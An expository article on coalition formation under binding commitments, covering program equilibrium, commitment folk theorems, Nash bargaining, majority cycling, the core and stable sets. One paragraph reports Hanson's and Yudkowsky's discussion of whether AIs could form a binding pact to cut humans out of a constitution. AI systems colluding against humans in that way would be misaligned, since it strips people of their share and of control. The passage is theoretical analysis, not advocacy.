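# Coalition formation when more than two agents can make binding commitments

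## What does binding commitment settle between two agents?

In coalition formation, agents who could each act alone form groups and settle what each group will do. The agents may be people, firms, political parties, states, or computer programs that act on someone's behalf. Standard examples are cartels, customs unions, lobbies and the joint provision of public goods. In *Coalition Formation*, a survey of the theory, Ray and Vohra (2013) separate two problems that such groups face. Enforcement is the problem of getting members to keep an agreement, and formation is the problem of who agrees with whom, and on what terms. Ray and Vohra assume that enforcement is solved and study formation. A binding agreement is one whose enforcement everyone can take for granted.

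Coalitions can be hard to form even when enforcing agreements costs nothing. Suppose several firms are negotiating a cartel, and a court will enforce whatever they sign. Each firm still has to consider what the others would do without it. If they would form a smaller cartel anyway, the firm that stays out will face one large competitor instead of many small ones, and it may earn more that way than from its share of the full cartel. Two agents don't face this problem, because if either refuses, both are left alone. The two-agent case therefore isolates what binding commitment can achieve by itself.

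### Basic terms

*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) defines a game as a decision problem with several decision makers whose decisions affect one another. A strategy is an agent's complete plan for playing the game, and a payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that agent. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by switching alone. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other feasible outcome would make some agent better off without making another worse off. A Nash equilibrium need not be Pareto efficient, and much of the interest in commitment comes from games where it is not.

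Serrano divides game theory into two branches. Non-cooperative theory deals with individual agents who can reach only self-enforcing agreements, which each agent wants to keep as long as the others do. Cooperative theory starts from coalitions, sets of agents who bind themselves to act jointly, and leaves out the details of moves and strategies to focus on what each coalition can obtain. A coalition's worth is the total payoff its members can secure together. If utility is transferable, the members can divide that worth however they like, which in practice requires something like money that they all value equally. An agent's disagreement payoff is what it gets if negotiations fail.

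### The public-good game

Two agents can each contribute to a shared project. Each contribution subtracts 1 from the contributor's payoff and adds 0.6 to both agents' payoffs. If both contribute, each receives 1.2 minus 1, or 0.2. If only one contributes, that agent ends up with -0.4 and the other with 0.6. Each cell below lists agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 does not |
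|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 contributes** | 0.2, 0.2 | -0.4, 0.6 |
| **Agent 1 does not** | 0.6, -0.4 | 0, 0 |

Each agent gains 0.4 by withholding its contribution, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore that neither contributes, although both would prefer that both did. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is defined by its ranking of payoffs: exploiting a cooperator is best (here 0.6), followed by mutual cooperation (0.2), mutual defection (0), and cooperating alone (-0.4).

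A binding contract to contribute removes the problem. The two-agent coalition has a worth of 0.4, and each agent alone has a worth of 0, so the agents gain a surplus of 0.4 by signing.

The agents can get the same result without a joint contract if one of them makes a conditional commitment, which ties its action to what the other does or has committed to do. Suppose agent 1 commits to contribute if and only if agent 2 contributes. Agent 2 then gets 0.2 if it contributes and 0 if it doesn't, because it can no longer get 0.6 by letting agent 1 contribute alone. Committing never to contribute would benefit agent 2 if agent 1 always contributed, but it gains agent 2 nothing here because agent 1 would not contribute either.

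If both agents make conditional commitments and each commits to match the other, the commitments fit two outcomes, one where both contribute and one where neither does. If one commits to match and the other to do the opposite, no outcome fits. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, add a rule for these cases. If one of the outcomes that fit is at least as good for every agent as all the others that fit, the agents get that outcome. Otherwise, they get the worst payoff in the game. Under this rule, two matching commitments lead both agents to contribute, and an agent who switches to doing the opposite gets the worst payoff.

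In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) instead let each agent's commitment depend on the other's commitment, but not on the action that results from it. They show why this restriction matters with an example of two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can honour both advertisements. This conflict could not arise if each advertisement had to name a definite price for every advertisement the rival might place.

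### Programs that read each other

The best-known model of this second kind is program equilibrium. Each agent submits a computer program, which can read the text of the other programs and then selects its owner's strategy. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the agents choose programs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 article by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave it the form that later work uses, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with themselves.

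In the public-good game, the one-line program contributes only if the other agent's program is identical to it. When both agents submit this program, both contribute and each gets 0.2, even though they play the game only once. If one agent submits anything else, the other agent's program does not contribute, and the deviator gets at most 0.

Tennenholtz's general theorem is that program equilibria can produce every feasible combination of individually rational payoffs and no others. A payoff is individually rational if it is at least the agent's threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold the agent to when it responds as well as it can. In the public-good game, the worst one agent can do to the other is withhold its contribution, and the other's best response is to withhold too, so each threat point is 0.

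The proof generalises the one-line program. For any target outcome that gives each agent at least its threat point, both agents can submit the same program, which contains each agent's part in the target and a punishment strategy that holds a deviator to its threat point. If the texts match, the programs play the target. If one agent submits something different, the other's program punishes it, and the deviator gets no more than its threat point, which is no better for it than the target. Conversely, neither agent would settle for less than its threat point, because it can guarantee itself that much with a program that ignores the other program.

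When programs decide whether to cooperate by checking that their texts match exactly, two programs that behave identically but differ by a single character count as different, and cooperation fails. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls these equilibria "very brittle" and studies programs that run the opponent's program instead, so that programs that act the same are treated the same.

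### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues replaced programs with commitment devices, which are more general. A commitment device is anything that picks an action for its owner in response to the other agent's device. Their example is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better, and if both spouses hire one, they cooperate. The devices are voluntary in that either spouse may still play the original game without a lawyer, and the other side's lawyer cannot tell in advance how that spouse will behave.

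Every finite two-player game has a set of voluntary commitment devices whose equilibria produce all the feasible, individually rational payoffs. This theorem resembles what economists call "folk theorems" for repeated games, where the fear of future punishment sustains cooperation, but here a single round is enough.

This goes further than Tennenholtz's result in games where the agents need to coordinate a random choice. Take a game in which each agent either fights or relinquishes. Two fighters get 2 each, a fighter facing an agent who relinquishes gets 10 while the other gets 0, and if both relinquish they get nothing. A coin toss over who fights would give each an expected 5. Tennenholtz's programs can randomise, but only independently of each other, and the best they can do symmetrically is to fight with probability 5/8, for an expected payoff of 3.125 each. (Kalai and colleagues give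 the same figure for a slightly more complicated version of the game.)

The proof uses a coin toss that neither agent can rig. Each agent writes 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. The first agent is the fighter if the numbers match, and the second is if they differ. If either agent picks its number at random, the two results are equally likely, whatever the other has written. The general construction works the same way. Each device names a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices name the same lottery, the fractional part of the sum of the two numbers decides the draw. Otherwise, each agent plays its fallback. In equilibrium, the agents name the same lottery, pick their numbers uniformly at random, and choose fallbacks that punish the other for naming a different lottery. Neither agent gains by deviating, because changing its number does not change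 the odds and naming a different lottery triggers the punishment.

The extra power makes no difference in the public-good game. Payoffs depend separately on each agent's probability of contributing, so independent randomisation already achieves every feasible combination of payoffs.

Both theorems assume complete information, meaning that each agent knows the game and the other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* treats private information as another source of inefficiency that most of this literature has neglected. It adds devices that let an agent reveal what it knows only if the other does something in return.

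### Which efficient outcome?

The folk theorems establish that efficient outcomes are possible, but they allow many of them. In one program equilibrium of the public-good game, both agents contribute and each gets 0.2. In another, agent 1 always contributes and agent 2 contributes with probability 2/3, which gives agent 1 an expected payoff of 0 and agent 2 an expected payoff of 1/3. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, and so is every outcome between them.

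An agent that can commit first may try to exploit this. Agent 2 might commit to contribute with probability 0.7 if agent 1 contributes for certain, and otherwise not at all. Agent 1 would get 0.02 by going along and 0 by refusing, so it should go along, and agent 2 would get 0.32. Refusing to contribute at all failed because it destroyed the surplus, but this commitment preserves the surplus and gives agent 2 most of it. If both agents make such commitments at once, their demands conflict and both may end up with nothing.

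Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They picture a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, any of which would take effect if both signed it. They expect the two to settle on a contract by talking, but their theorem does not determine which one.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) started from the payoff pairs that two agents could reach by agreement and their payoffs if they disagree, then listed conditions that a reasonable solution should satisfy. No feasible alternative should be better for both agents. If the situation is symmetric, the agents should gain equally. Removing options that the agents did not choose should not change their choice. Multiplying one agent's payoffs by a positive constant should not change it either, because the units of utility are arbitrary. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the outcome that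 maximises the product of the two agents' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

We can rescale the payoffs so that disagreement is worth 0 to each agent and the outcome with the largest product of payoffs is (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because some mixture of that outcome with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set in which no point has a sum above 2. In that larger set, the only efficient and symmetric choice is (1, 1). Removing the extra options to return to the original set doesn't change the choice.

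In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter nine objects without money. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack, for a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 20 to Bill and 4 to Jack. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56.

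Suppose the numbers are dollars and the two can also pay each other. The best trade moves only the book, the pen, the toy and the knife, for a total gain of 18. Nash's rule gives each of them 9, so Bill pays Jack to equalize their gains. With transferable utility, the rule always gives each agent its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus. In the public-good game, each agent gets 0.2. If agent 1 could secure 0.1 without an agreement while agent 2 still had 0, they would split the worth of 0.4, with 0.25 going to agent 1 and 0.15 to agent 2.

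So the bargaining solution depends a good deal on the disagreement payoffs. In his 1950 article, Nash considered only situations in which neither agent can affect the other without the other's consent, which is not true of the public-good game. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which threats matter. This changes little in the public-good game, because each agent's harshest threat is to withhold its contribution, which it would do anyway without an agreement. The solution also depends on the axioms chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms yields a different unique solution. The ability to make binding agreements does not by itself favour either solution.

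Binding commitment does more to ensure efficiency than to determine how two agents split the gains. Ray and Vohra remark that two players cannot end up with an inefficient outcome in their framework, which assumes complete information as well as enforcement. If full cooperation is better for both than acting separately, it must be the equilibrium outcome. This holds even when there are externalities, which are effects of one coalition's choices on agents outside it. The public-good game has a large externality, since each contribution is worth 0.6 to an agent who did not make it. But with only two agents, either one's refusal prevents the agreement, and with it the contribution the refuser would have benefited from.

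## What goes wrong when a third agent can commit?

If one of two agents refuses an agreement, the other has nobody left to sign with, but among three agents, any two can sign without the third. This creates two problems. An agent inside an agreement may get a better offer from someone outside it, and an agent may do best by making sure in advance that it will never have to join one.

### A majority that can always be outbid

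In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a post about decision problems he could not solve, Yudkowsky (2009) describes a puzzle he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take 1/6 each and leave the other four with nothing. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders 1/8 each and keep 1/4 each. The outsiders prefer 1/8 to nothing, the two organisers prefer 1/4 to 1/6, and together they are a majority.

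The new deal is no more stable than the old one, because two of the agents who get 1/8 can join the four who now get nothing, and these six can take 1/6 each. A different six agents are then in the position that the first six held at the start.

However a coalition of six divides the pie, the two members with the smallest shares have at most 1/3 of it between them. If they join the four outsiders, the new group controls the whole pie, so it can raise all six members' shares. Giving all ten agents a share doesn't prevent such defections either, because the game has an empty core, which means that for every division, some group can do better by acting on its own.

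Three agents are enough to produce the puzzle. In the three-agent surplus game, one agent alone is worth 0, any two are worth an amount *a*, and all three are worth 1. Under majority voting *a* equals 1, because any two agents can take everything. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, one commenter wrote out a series of proposals for dividing 100 units among A, B and C:

| Proposer | A gets | B gets | C gets | Who prefers this to the previous proposal |
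|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | |
| C | 0 | 55 | 45 | B and C |
| A | 50 | 0 | 50 | A and C |
| B | 55 | 45 | 0 | A and B |
| C | 0 | 55 | 45 | B and C |

The last proposal is the same as the second, so the agents can go round forever.

With two agents, a majority means both of them, so neither can take a better offer elsewhere and only Nash's bargaining problem remains.

### Von Neumann's three-person game

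The difficulty dates back to the start of modern game theory. John von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928) is mainly about two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The paper ends by turning to three players, as Leonard (2006) describes in *From Chess to Catastrophe*.

Von Neumann asked whether each player could have a definite value, the amount it should expect from the game. The three values must sum to zero, and any two players' values must sum to at least what that pair can secure together. Adding the three pairs' conditions counts every value twice, so all three can hold only if the pairs' amounts sum to zero or less. (Leonard's text reverses this inequality, but the conditions imply the form given here.) In many games the amounts sum to more than zero, and two players can then gain by joining to "rob" the third.

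The pie fits this scheme if each of three agents first puts in a stake of 1/3. Any two agents who join forces win the third's stake of 1/3, so the amounts the three possible pairs can secure sum to 1. By von Neumann's formulas, an agent who gets into a coalition gains 1/6 and an agent left out loses 1/3. The rules don't determine which pair will form, so von Neumann suggested treating each agent's chance of getting in as 2/3. Each agent's expected gain is then zero. With the stake added back, each agent gets half the pie with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1/3.

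An agent might expect that average before anyone negotiates, but the three would not keep to it as an agreement. Von Neumann wrote that negotiation brings in "struggle", an element "entirely foreign to the stereotyped and well-balanced two-person game". He then left game theory for about ten years (Leonard 2009, *New Light on von Neumann*) and returned to it in his 1944 book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

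### Replies to the pie puzzle

Hanson's puzzle doesn't specify when a vote becomes final or whether anyone enforces a coalition's promises. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post filled these gaps in different ways.

One commenter pointed out that social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, knows the problem as majority cycling. The standard example is Condorcet's paradox, in which each voter has a consistent ranking of three options but the majority does not. The three proposals that repeat in the table above form exactly this pattern:

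| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 55-45-0 | 50-0-50 | 0-55-45 |
| **B** | 0-55-45 | 55-45-0 | 50-0-50 |
| **C** | 50-0-50 | 0-55-45 | 55-45-0 |

One majority prefers 50-0-50 to 0-55-45, another prefers 55-45-0 to 50-0-50, and a third prefers 0-55-45 to 55-45-0, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The cycle ends only if a rule makes some vote final. If the agents vote on two of the proposals and then vote between the winner and the remaining one, and everyone votes for what they prefer at each stage, the proposal held back until last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the division.

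Several commenters recommended splitting the pie equally, because anyone who upsets an equal split risks being left out of the next coalition. One of them argued more precisely that if three agents go round the cycle until something stops them at an arbitrary moment, each can expect about a third of the pie, so none gains on average by abandoning an equal split. (In the cycle above, the averages are 35 for A, 33.3 for B and 31.7 for C.) An agent that dislikes risk would prefer the certain third.

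This argument assumes that every deal stays provisional until the bargaining stops. If two agents can sign a final agreement straight away, they can take 50 each and run no risk. Even if deals are provisional, the argument doesn't favour the equal split. If A and B have 50 each, C needs one of them to help break the deal, but that agent would be trading 50 for a gamble worth about 33. The fear of endless bargaining therefore protects 50-50-0 at least as well as 33-33-33, so A and B could abandon the equal split for 50-50-0 without expecting to set off the cycle.

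Hanson's use of the puzzle has a similar weakness. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson suggested that a constitution governing humans and AIs would stay in place, because any pact among the AIs to cut out the humans would soon give way to another. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on this. Fear of the chaos that might follow could deter the AIs from making such a pact, but only if they can't make it final, because a final pact leaves no later round of bargaining to fear.

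Another commenter proposed a coalition whose members promise not to defect. An organiser would pick the five agents who seemed most likely to keep the promise, and all six would take 1/6 each. If any members defected, the rest would stay together, exclude them, and offer outsiders slightly more than 1/6 to take their places.

This plan works against Hanson's original defection. Suppose two members leave and offer the four outsiders 1/8 each. The four loyal members need only two outsiders to restore their majority, so they offer two of them slightly more than 1/6 each. To compete, the defectors would have to give each of the four outsiders more than 1/6, leaving less than 1/3 for the two of them, so they would have done better to stay. But the plan fails if the defectors can hold a final vote before the loyal members make their offer, because the outsiders must still be free to change sides.

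The plan also fails against a larger defection. Five members can expel the sixth, recruit one outsider for 1/20 of the pie, and take 0.19 each, which is more than 1/6. The expelled member can't form a majority even with all four original outsiders, because together they have only five votes. In this case, the promise holds only if something other than the threat of replacement enforces it.

Such enforcement could be a penalty on each agent that breaks its agreement. A loss from switching coalitions would have the same effect, and one commenter suggested that agents might find it easier to adjust shares within a coalition than to leave it. The penalty needed depends on the agreement. Two members of a six-agent coalition can leave with the four outsiders and gain as much as 1/3 of the pie each, so the penalty must be at least 1/3. Under an equal ten-way split, six agents must leave together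 to win a vote. They already have 6/10 of the pie, so they can gain at most 4/10 between them, and a penalty of 1/15 each is enough.

The equal split is therefore much easier to enforce once all ten have signed it. But enforcement makes the first agreement last even if it leaves some agents out. If the penalty is large enough to protect a coalition of six, any six agents who sign first can keep 1/6 each instead of 1/10.

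Another commenter objected that the outsiders in the puzzle are too passive. When two members offer them 1/8, the outsiders can go to two of the members who are about to lose their places and ask for more. Those members would accept any price below 1/4 per outsider, because otherwise they would get nothing. So the outsiders can raise their price, but other agents can still outbid the resulting deal.

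To predict a result, we need to know who may propose, who may reply, and when an accepted proposal becomes binding. If A proposes a division, the agents vote immediately, and rejection leaves everyone with nothing, A can offer B one unit and keep 99. B can hold out for 50 only if it has some alternative, such as a chance to make its own proposal, so the 50-50-0 outcome predicted in the same discussion requires more than an immediate vote. One commenter suggested letting the agents take turns, with delay reducing the total to be divided, so that their shares would depend on their patience. These rules can end the cycle, but they also give an advantage to whichever agent moves first.

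Another suggestion was to vote at random. Its author noted that the puzzle has no strong Nash equilibrium, a list of strategies from which no group of agents can gain by switching together. In his simplified version, three agents vote on who gets two slices of cake. Each votes for itself and one randomly chosen partner. If two votes match, which happens with probability 3/4, that pair gets the cake. Otherwise they all vote again, so each agent gets 2/3 of a slice on average. But A and B could agree beforehand to vote for each other and get a whole slice each. Random voting therefore solves the problem only if the agents can't make the binding agreements that caused it.

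### The gain from staying out

Every agent wants to be inside the winning coalition in the pie puzzle, but outside the contributing coalition in the public-good game. Each contribution still takes 1 from the contributor and gives every agent 0.6, but there are now three agents.

| Number of contributors | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 0 |
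| 1 | -0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | | 2.4 |

A contract that binds all three agents to contribute gives each of them 0.8. But suppose that agent 3, before anyone signs, irrevocably commits never to contribute. Agents 1 and 2 can still sign a contract between themselves, which gives them 0.2 each instead of 0. If they do, agent 3 gets 1.2, which is 0.4 more than under the full agreement. The other two each get 0.6 less, and the total falls from 2.4 to 1.6.

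If there were only two agents and one committed to staying out, the whole surplus would be lost. Adding a third agent makes staying out profitable because the other two still gain from cooperating.

Only one agent can profit by committing to stay out. If two do, the third would lose 0.4 by contributing alone, so it won't, and everyone gets 0. Suppose all three decide at the same time whether to stay out, and those who don't then sign a contract whenever it benefits them. Each agent wants to stay out if neither of the others does, but prefers to remain available if exactly one other stays out, because it then gets 0.2 instead of 0.

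The agents therefore need to coordinate on who will free ride, and nothing in the game determines which one. If they treat each other alike and choose at random, there is an equilibrium in which each stays out with probability 1/2. Staying out yields 1.2 if both others remain available, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.3. Remaining available also averages 0.3, because it yields 0.8 a quarter of the time, 0.2 half of the time, and 0 otherwise. Half of the time, at least two agents stay out and nobody contributes. Although the agents can make enforceable contracts throughout, each expects less than half of the 0.8 that it could get from full cooperation.

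Agents 1 and 2 could try to prevent this by committing first to contribute only if all three do. Agent 3 would then get 0.8 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it would join. But if agent 3 has already committed to stay out, the condition can no longer change its choice, and agents 1 and 2 each lose their remaining 0.2. Whether conditional commitments can keep a large group together therefore depends partly on whether the agents can make them before someone opts out.

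If agent 3 can revise its commitment, the others could also pay it to contribute. Contributing would lower its own payoff by 0.4 and raise each of the others' by 0.6, so all three could gain from a deal. But agent 3 would demand a final payoff of at least the 1.2 it already gets by staying out. The deal would restore the full total of 2.4 while rewarding agent 3 for having refused at the start.

Agent 3's plan also depends on whether the other two can bind themselves to each other. If they couldn't, neither would contribute, and agent 3 would get nothing by staying out. In *The story of conflict and cooperation*, Ismail (2018) argues that models in which agents act separately also need an enforcer, to stop the agents from cooperating. In his example, a government decides whether to ban abortion, a patient decides whether to have one, and a clinic sets the price.

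Ismail ranks each party's outcomes from 1, the worst, to 4, the best. If the patient and clinic act separately, a ban prevents the abortion and the government gets 3. If they can coordinate, they go ahead at a low price despite the ban and the government gets 1. Legalising abortion gives the government 2 in either case. The government should therefore impose the ban only if it expects the other two not to cooperate. In the public-good game, by contrast, agent 3 should commit to stay out only if it expects the other two to cooperate.

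### Four questions to keep apart

A theory of coalitions has to explain which divisions are stable when any group can leave and make its own agreement and, separately, how the agents share the gains. For example, von Neumann could assign each agent in the majority game an average of 1/3 even though no division of the pie is safe from a better offer.

In the public-good game, two contributors get 0.4 between them if the third agent stays out but 1.6 if it contributes, so we also can't assign a pair a single value without assuming what the third agent will do. Finally, the order of agreements matters. Agent 3 gets 1.2 if it commits to stay out before the others act, but only 0.8 if they have already made their contributions conditional on agent 3 contributing.

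## Is there a division that no group would leave?

Suppose several agents have provisionally agreed how to share everything they can produce together. Some subset of them might do better by leaving and making its own agreement. The core is the set of divisions that no subset would want to leave. According to *On the closest balanced game* (2026), Gillies introduced the core while studying the stable set, and Shapley later made it a central concept of the theory.

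Write N for the set of all agents and v(S) for the worth of a coalition S. A division is in the core if it meets two conditions:

- the agents' payoffs add up to v(N), and
- for every coalition S, the payoffs of its members add up to at least v(S).

The members of a coalition S can all gain by leaving if and only if they get less than v(S) between them, because they can then produce v(S) themselves and share the difference. The definition assumes that a coalition's worth doesn't depend on what outsiders do, which is false in the public-good game.

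### The three-agent surplus game

Each pair in the surplus game can secure *a* and the three agents together can secure 1. A core division must therefore satisfy

x₁ + x₂ ≥ a, x₁ + x₃ ≥ a, x₂ + x₃ ≥ a.

Each payoff appears in two of these inequalities, so adding them gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3a. The payoffs sum to 1, so 2 ≥ 3a, and no core division exists if *a* is greater than 2/3. If *a* is 2/3 or less, the equal split is in the core, because it gives every pair 2/3.

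The inequalities also limit each agent's payoff. If agents 1 and 2 must get at least *a*, at most 1 − *a* remains for agent 3, which is also the amount the group would lose if agent 3 left. With *a* = 0.6, the limit is 0.4, and any division within this limit is in the core, including 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With *a* = 0.8, the limit is 0.2, so the three payoffs add up to at most 0.6. Since the total to be divided is 1, no division is in the core.

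Full cooperation is still efficient at *a* = 0.8. The three agents together produce 0.2 more than any pair, and they all know it. But any division they propose gives some pair less than the 0.8 it could get on its own.

The pairs need not be equally productive. In an example from Airiau's *Lecture notes on Coalitional Games*, A and B are worth 90 together, A and C 80, and B and C 70, while all three are worth 120. The pairs' worths sum to 240, twice 120, so each pair must get exactly its worth. The only possible division is 50 for A, 40 for B and 30 for C. If the three were worth slightly less, the core would be empty, and if they were worth slightly more, it would contain a range of divisions. With many agents, there are too many coalitions to check one by one, and deciding whether the core is empty becomes computationally hard.

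### The Bondareva-Shapley theorem

In the surplus game, adding up the pairs' claims was enough to decide whether the core was empty. The general version of this test comes from Bondareva (1963) and Shapley's *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

A collection of coalitions is balanced if we can give each coalition a positive weight so that, for every agent, the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. The weights can be thought of as shares of a day that each agent divides among its coalitions. A coalition with weight 1/2 operates for half a day with all its members present and produces half its worth. By the theorem, the core is non-empty if and only if no such schedule produces more than v(N), the amount the agents would get by spending the whole day together.

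One half of the proof uses the same addition as before. For any division in the core and any balanced collection, multiplying each coalition's inequality by its weight and adding the results counts each agent's payoff exactly once. The left side is therefore v(N), and the right side is the output of the part-time schedule. If some schedule produces more than v(N), no division is in the core.

The other half follows from the duality theorem of linear programming. The theorem implies that the smallest total payment that gives every coalition at least its worth equals the output of the most productive part-time schedule. If no schedule produces more than v(N), then v(N) is enough to satisfy every coalition at once.

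In the surplus game, each agent belongs to two of the three pairs, so a weight of 1/2 on each pair makes them balanced. This schedule produces 3*a*/2, which is at most 1 exactly when *a* is at most 2/3. The other schedules add no restriction. Three agents working alone produce 0, and a pair working alongside the remaining agent produces *a*. Every other schedule is a mixture of the schedules above and the one in which all three work together.

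The test also applies to the ten-agent pie, where any six agents can take everything. There are 210 coalitions of six, and each agent belongs to 126 of them. If each coalition has a weight of 1/126, the part-time coalitions would win 210/126 = 5/3 pies in total, more than the one available.

### Games where larger groups are more attractive

Every convex game has a nonempty core. An agent's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which the coalition's worth rises when the agent joins. A game is convex if this contribution never falls as the coalition grows.

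We can find a core division of a convex game by lining the agents up in any order and giving each one its marginal contribution to the agents ahead of it. These amounts add up to v(N). In any coalition S, each member has the earlier members of S ahead of it, and perhaps some other agents too. By convexity, it gets at least what it would have added to the earlier members of S alone. Those minimum amounts add up to v(S), so S gets at least its worth and has no reason to leave.

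In the surplus game, the agent who arrives first adds 0, the next adds *a*, and the last adds 1 − *a*. The game is convex if *a* is at most 0.5. When *a* = 0.5, the different orders of arrival produce three divisions, each of which gives two agents 0.5 and the remaining agent nothing. These divisions are the corners of the core, and every mixture of them is also in the core. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) states that in every convex game, the divisions obtained from the different orders are exactly the corners of the core.

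Convexity is sufficient for a non-empty core but not necessary. Between *a* = 1/2 and *a* = 2/3, the game is not convex because the last agent to arrive adds less than the one before, but no group can gain by leaving the equal split. At *a* = 0.8, paying marginal contributions gives the agents 0, 0.8 and 0.2 in order of arrival, so the first and last can leave together and get 0.8 instead of their combined 0.2.

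### How costly would leaving have to be?

Even when the core is empty, the gain from leaving may be small. Airiau remarks that a coalition may not bother to leave for a tiny gain if it loses something by forming a new one. The ε-core is the set of divisions that no coalition would leave if leaving meant losing an amount ε. The least core is the ε-core for the smallest ε at which it is not empty.

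In the surplus game, each pair now needs to get only a − ε. Adding the three inequalities gives 2 ≥ 3(a − ε), so ε must be at least a − 2/3. If the cost applies to each member that leaves instead of to the coalition as a whole, half as much is enough, because two agents pay it.

| Worth of a pair | Core | Smallest stabilising cost per coalition | Smallest stabilising cost per member |
|---|---|---|---|
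| 0.5 | No agent gets more than 0.5 | None needed | None needed |
| 2/3 | Equal split only | None needed | None needed |
| 0.8 | Empty | 2/15 | 1/15 |
| 1 | Empty | 1/3 | 1/6 |

When *a* is above 2/3, the smallest cost of leaving that makes any division stable works only for the equal split. A higher cost also makes unequal divisions stable, just as a large enough penalty protected a coalition of six in the ten-agent pie. With *a* = 0.8 and a cost of 0.2 per coalition, the ceiling on each agent's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so a division of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 becomes stable. With a cost of 0.8, even a division that gives one agent everything is stable.

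A subsidy can also keep the agents together. At *a* = 0.8, the smallest total that satisfies all three pairs is 1.2, so an outsider could add 0.2 on condition that all three stay. Each would get 0.4, and no pair could get more than 0.8 by leaving.

Reducing every coalition's worth by the same amount is somewhat arbitrary when only some of them are responsible for the empty core. *On the closest balanced game* proposes using the core of the nearest game that has a non-empty one, where distance is the (weighted) Euclidean distance between the two games' lists of worths. In the surplus game, both methods give the same result if we hold the full group's worth at 1, because the pairs are identical. The nearest such game reduces each pair's worth to 2/3, and the equal split is again the only division in the core.

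### Stable sets

Even if groups can leave without penalty and some group would leave any given division, the agents may still have a settled way of dividing things. Von Neumann and Morgenstern tried to capture this with the stable set in their 1944 book. One division dominates another if the members of some coalition all prefer it and can secure their shares of it by themselves. A set of divisions is stable if no division in it dominates another in it, and every division outside it is dominated by one inside. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of such a set as a "standard of behavior" that a society might accept.

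In the majority game, where *a* = 1, the three equal pair splits form a stable set:

(1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2), (0, 1/2, 1/2).

Moving from one of these three divisions to another makes one agent better off and one worse off, and leaves the third unchanged. One agent alone cannot bring about the change, so none of the three dominates another. In any other division, at most one agent gets 1/2 or more, because if two agents did, they would have exactly 1/2 each and the division would be one of the three. So at least two agents get less than 1/2, and both can gain by splitting everything equally between themselves.

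This gives a more definite answer to the cycle of proposals for dividing 100 units among A, B and C. When A and B have 50 each, C can offer B 55. The resulting division dominates the existing one, but it is not in the stable set, and A and C can overturn it by taking 50 each. B would briefly gain 5 and then end up with nothing. On this view, the equal split between A and B is stable despite C's better offer to B, because that offer won't last.

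The theory still doesn't determine which pair will form. It doesn't determine the standard of behavior either, because the majority game has other stable sets. Suppose that agent 3 always gets 0.1 and the other two divide 0.9 in any way they like. None of these divisions dominates another, because whatever agent 1 gains, agent 2 loses. If agent 3 gets more than 0.1, the other two have less than 0.9 between them, and both can gain by splitting 0.9 instead. If agent 3 gets less than 0.1, at least one of the others has less than 0.9, and agent 3 can offer that one 0.9 and keep 0.1. These divisions therefore form a stable set, although nothing in the rules of the game explains why agent 3 should be the one treated poorly. Replacing 0.1 with any other amount from 0 up to, but not including, 1/2 gives another stable set.

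A stable set always contains the whole core, because no division dominates one in the core. Shapley (1965) proved in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that the core of a convex game is its only stable set. The surplus game at *a* = 0.5 is convex, so its only stable set consists of every division that gives no agent more than 0.5.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted every game to have at least one stable set. They wrote that there could be "no concessions as regards existence" and that a counterexample would call for a fundamental change in the theory. They had found a stable set in every case they had considered, but had no general proof. Lucas (1968), in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution*, proved that one game with ten agents has none. In this game, all ten agents together are worth 5, five separate pairs are worth 1 each, the five odd-numbered agents together are worth 4, and various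 other coalitions are worth less. The game has a non-empty core, which includes the division that gives each odd-numbered agent 0.9 and its partner 0.1. But no set of divisions that includes the core satisfies both of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

### Would the next group leave too?

B turned down 55 units because the offer would not last. Under the definition of the core, however, a coalition blocks a division whenever its members would gain immediately, even if their new agreement would not last.

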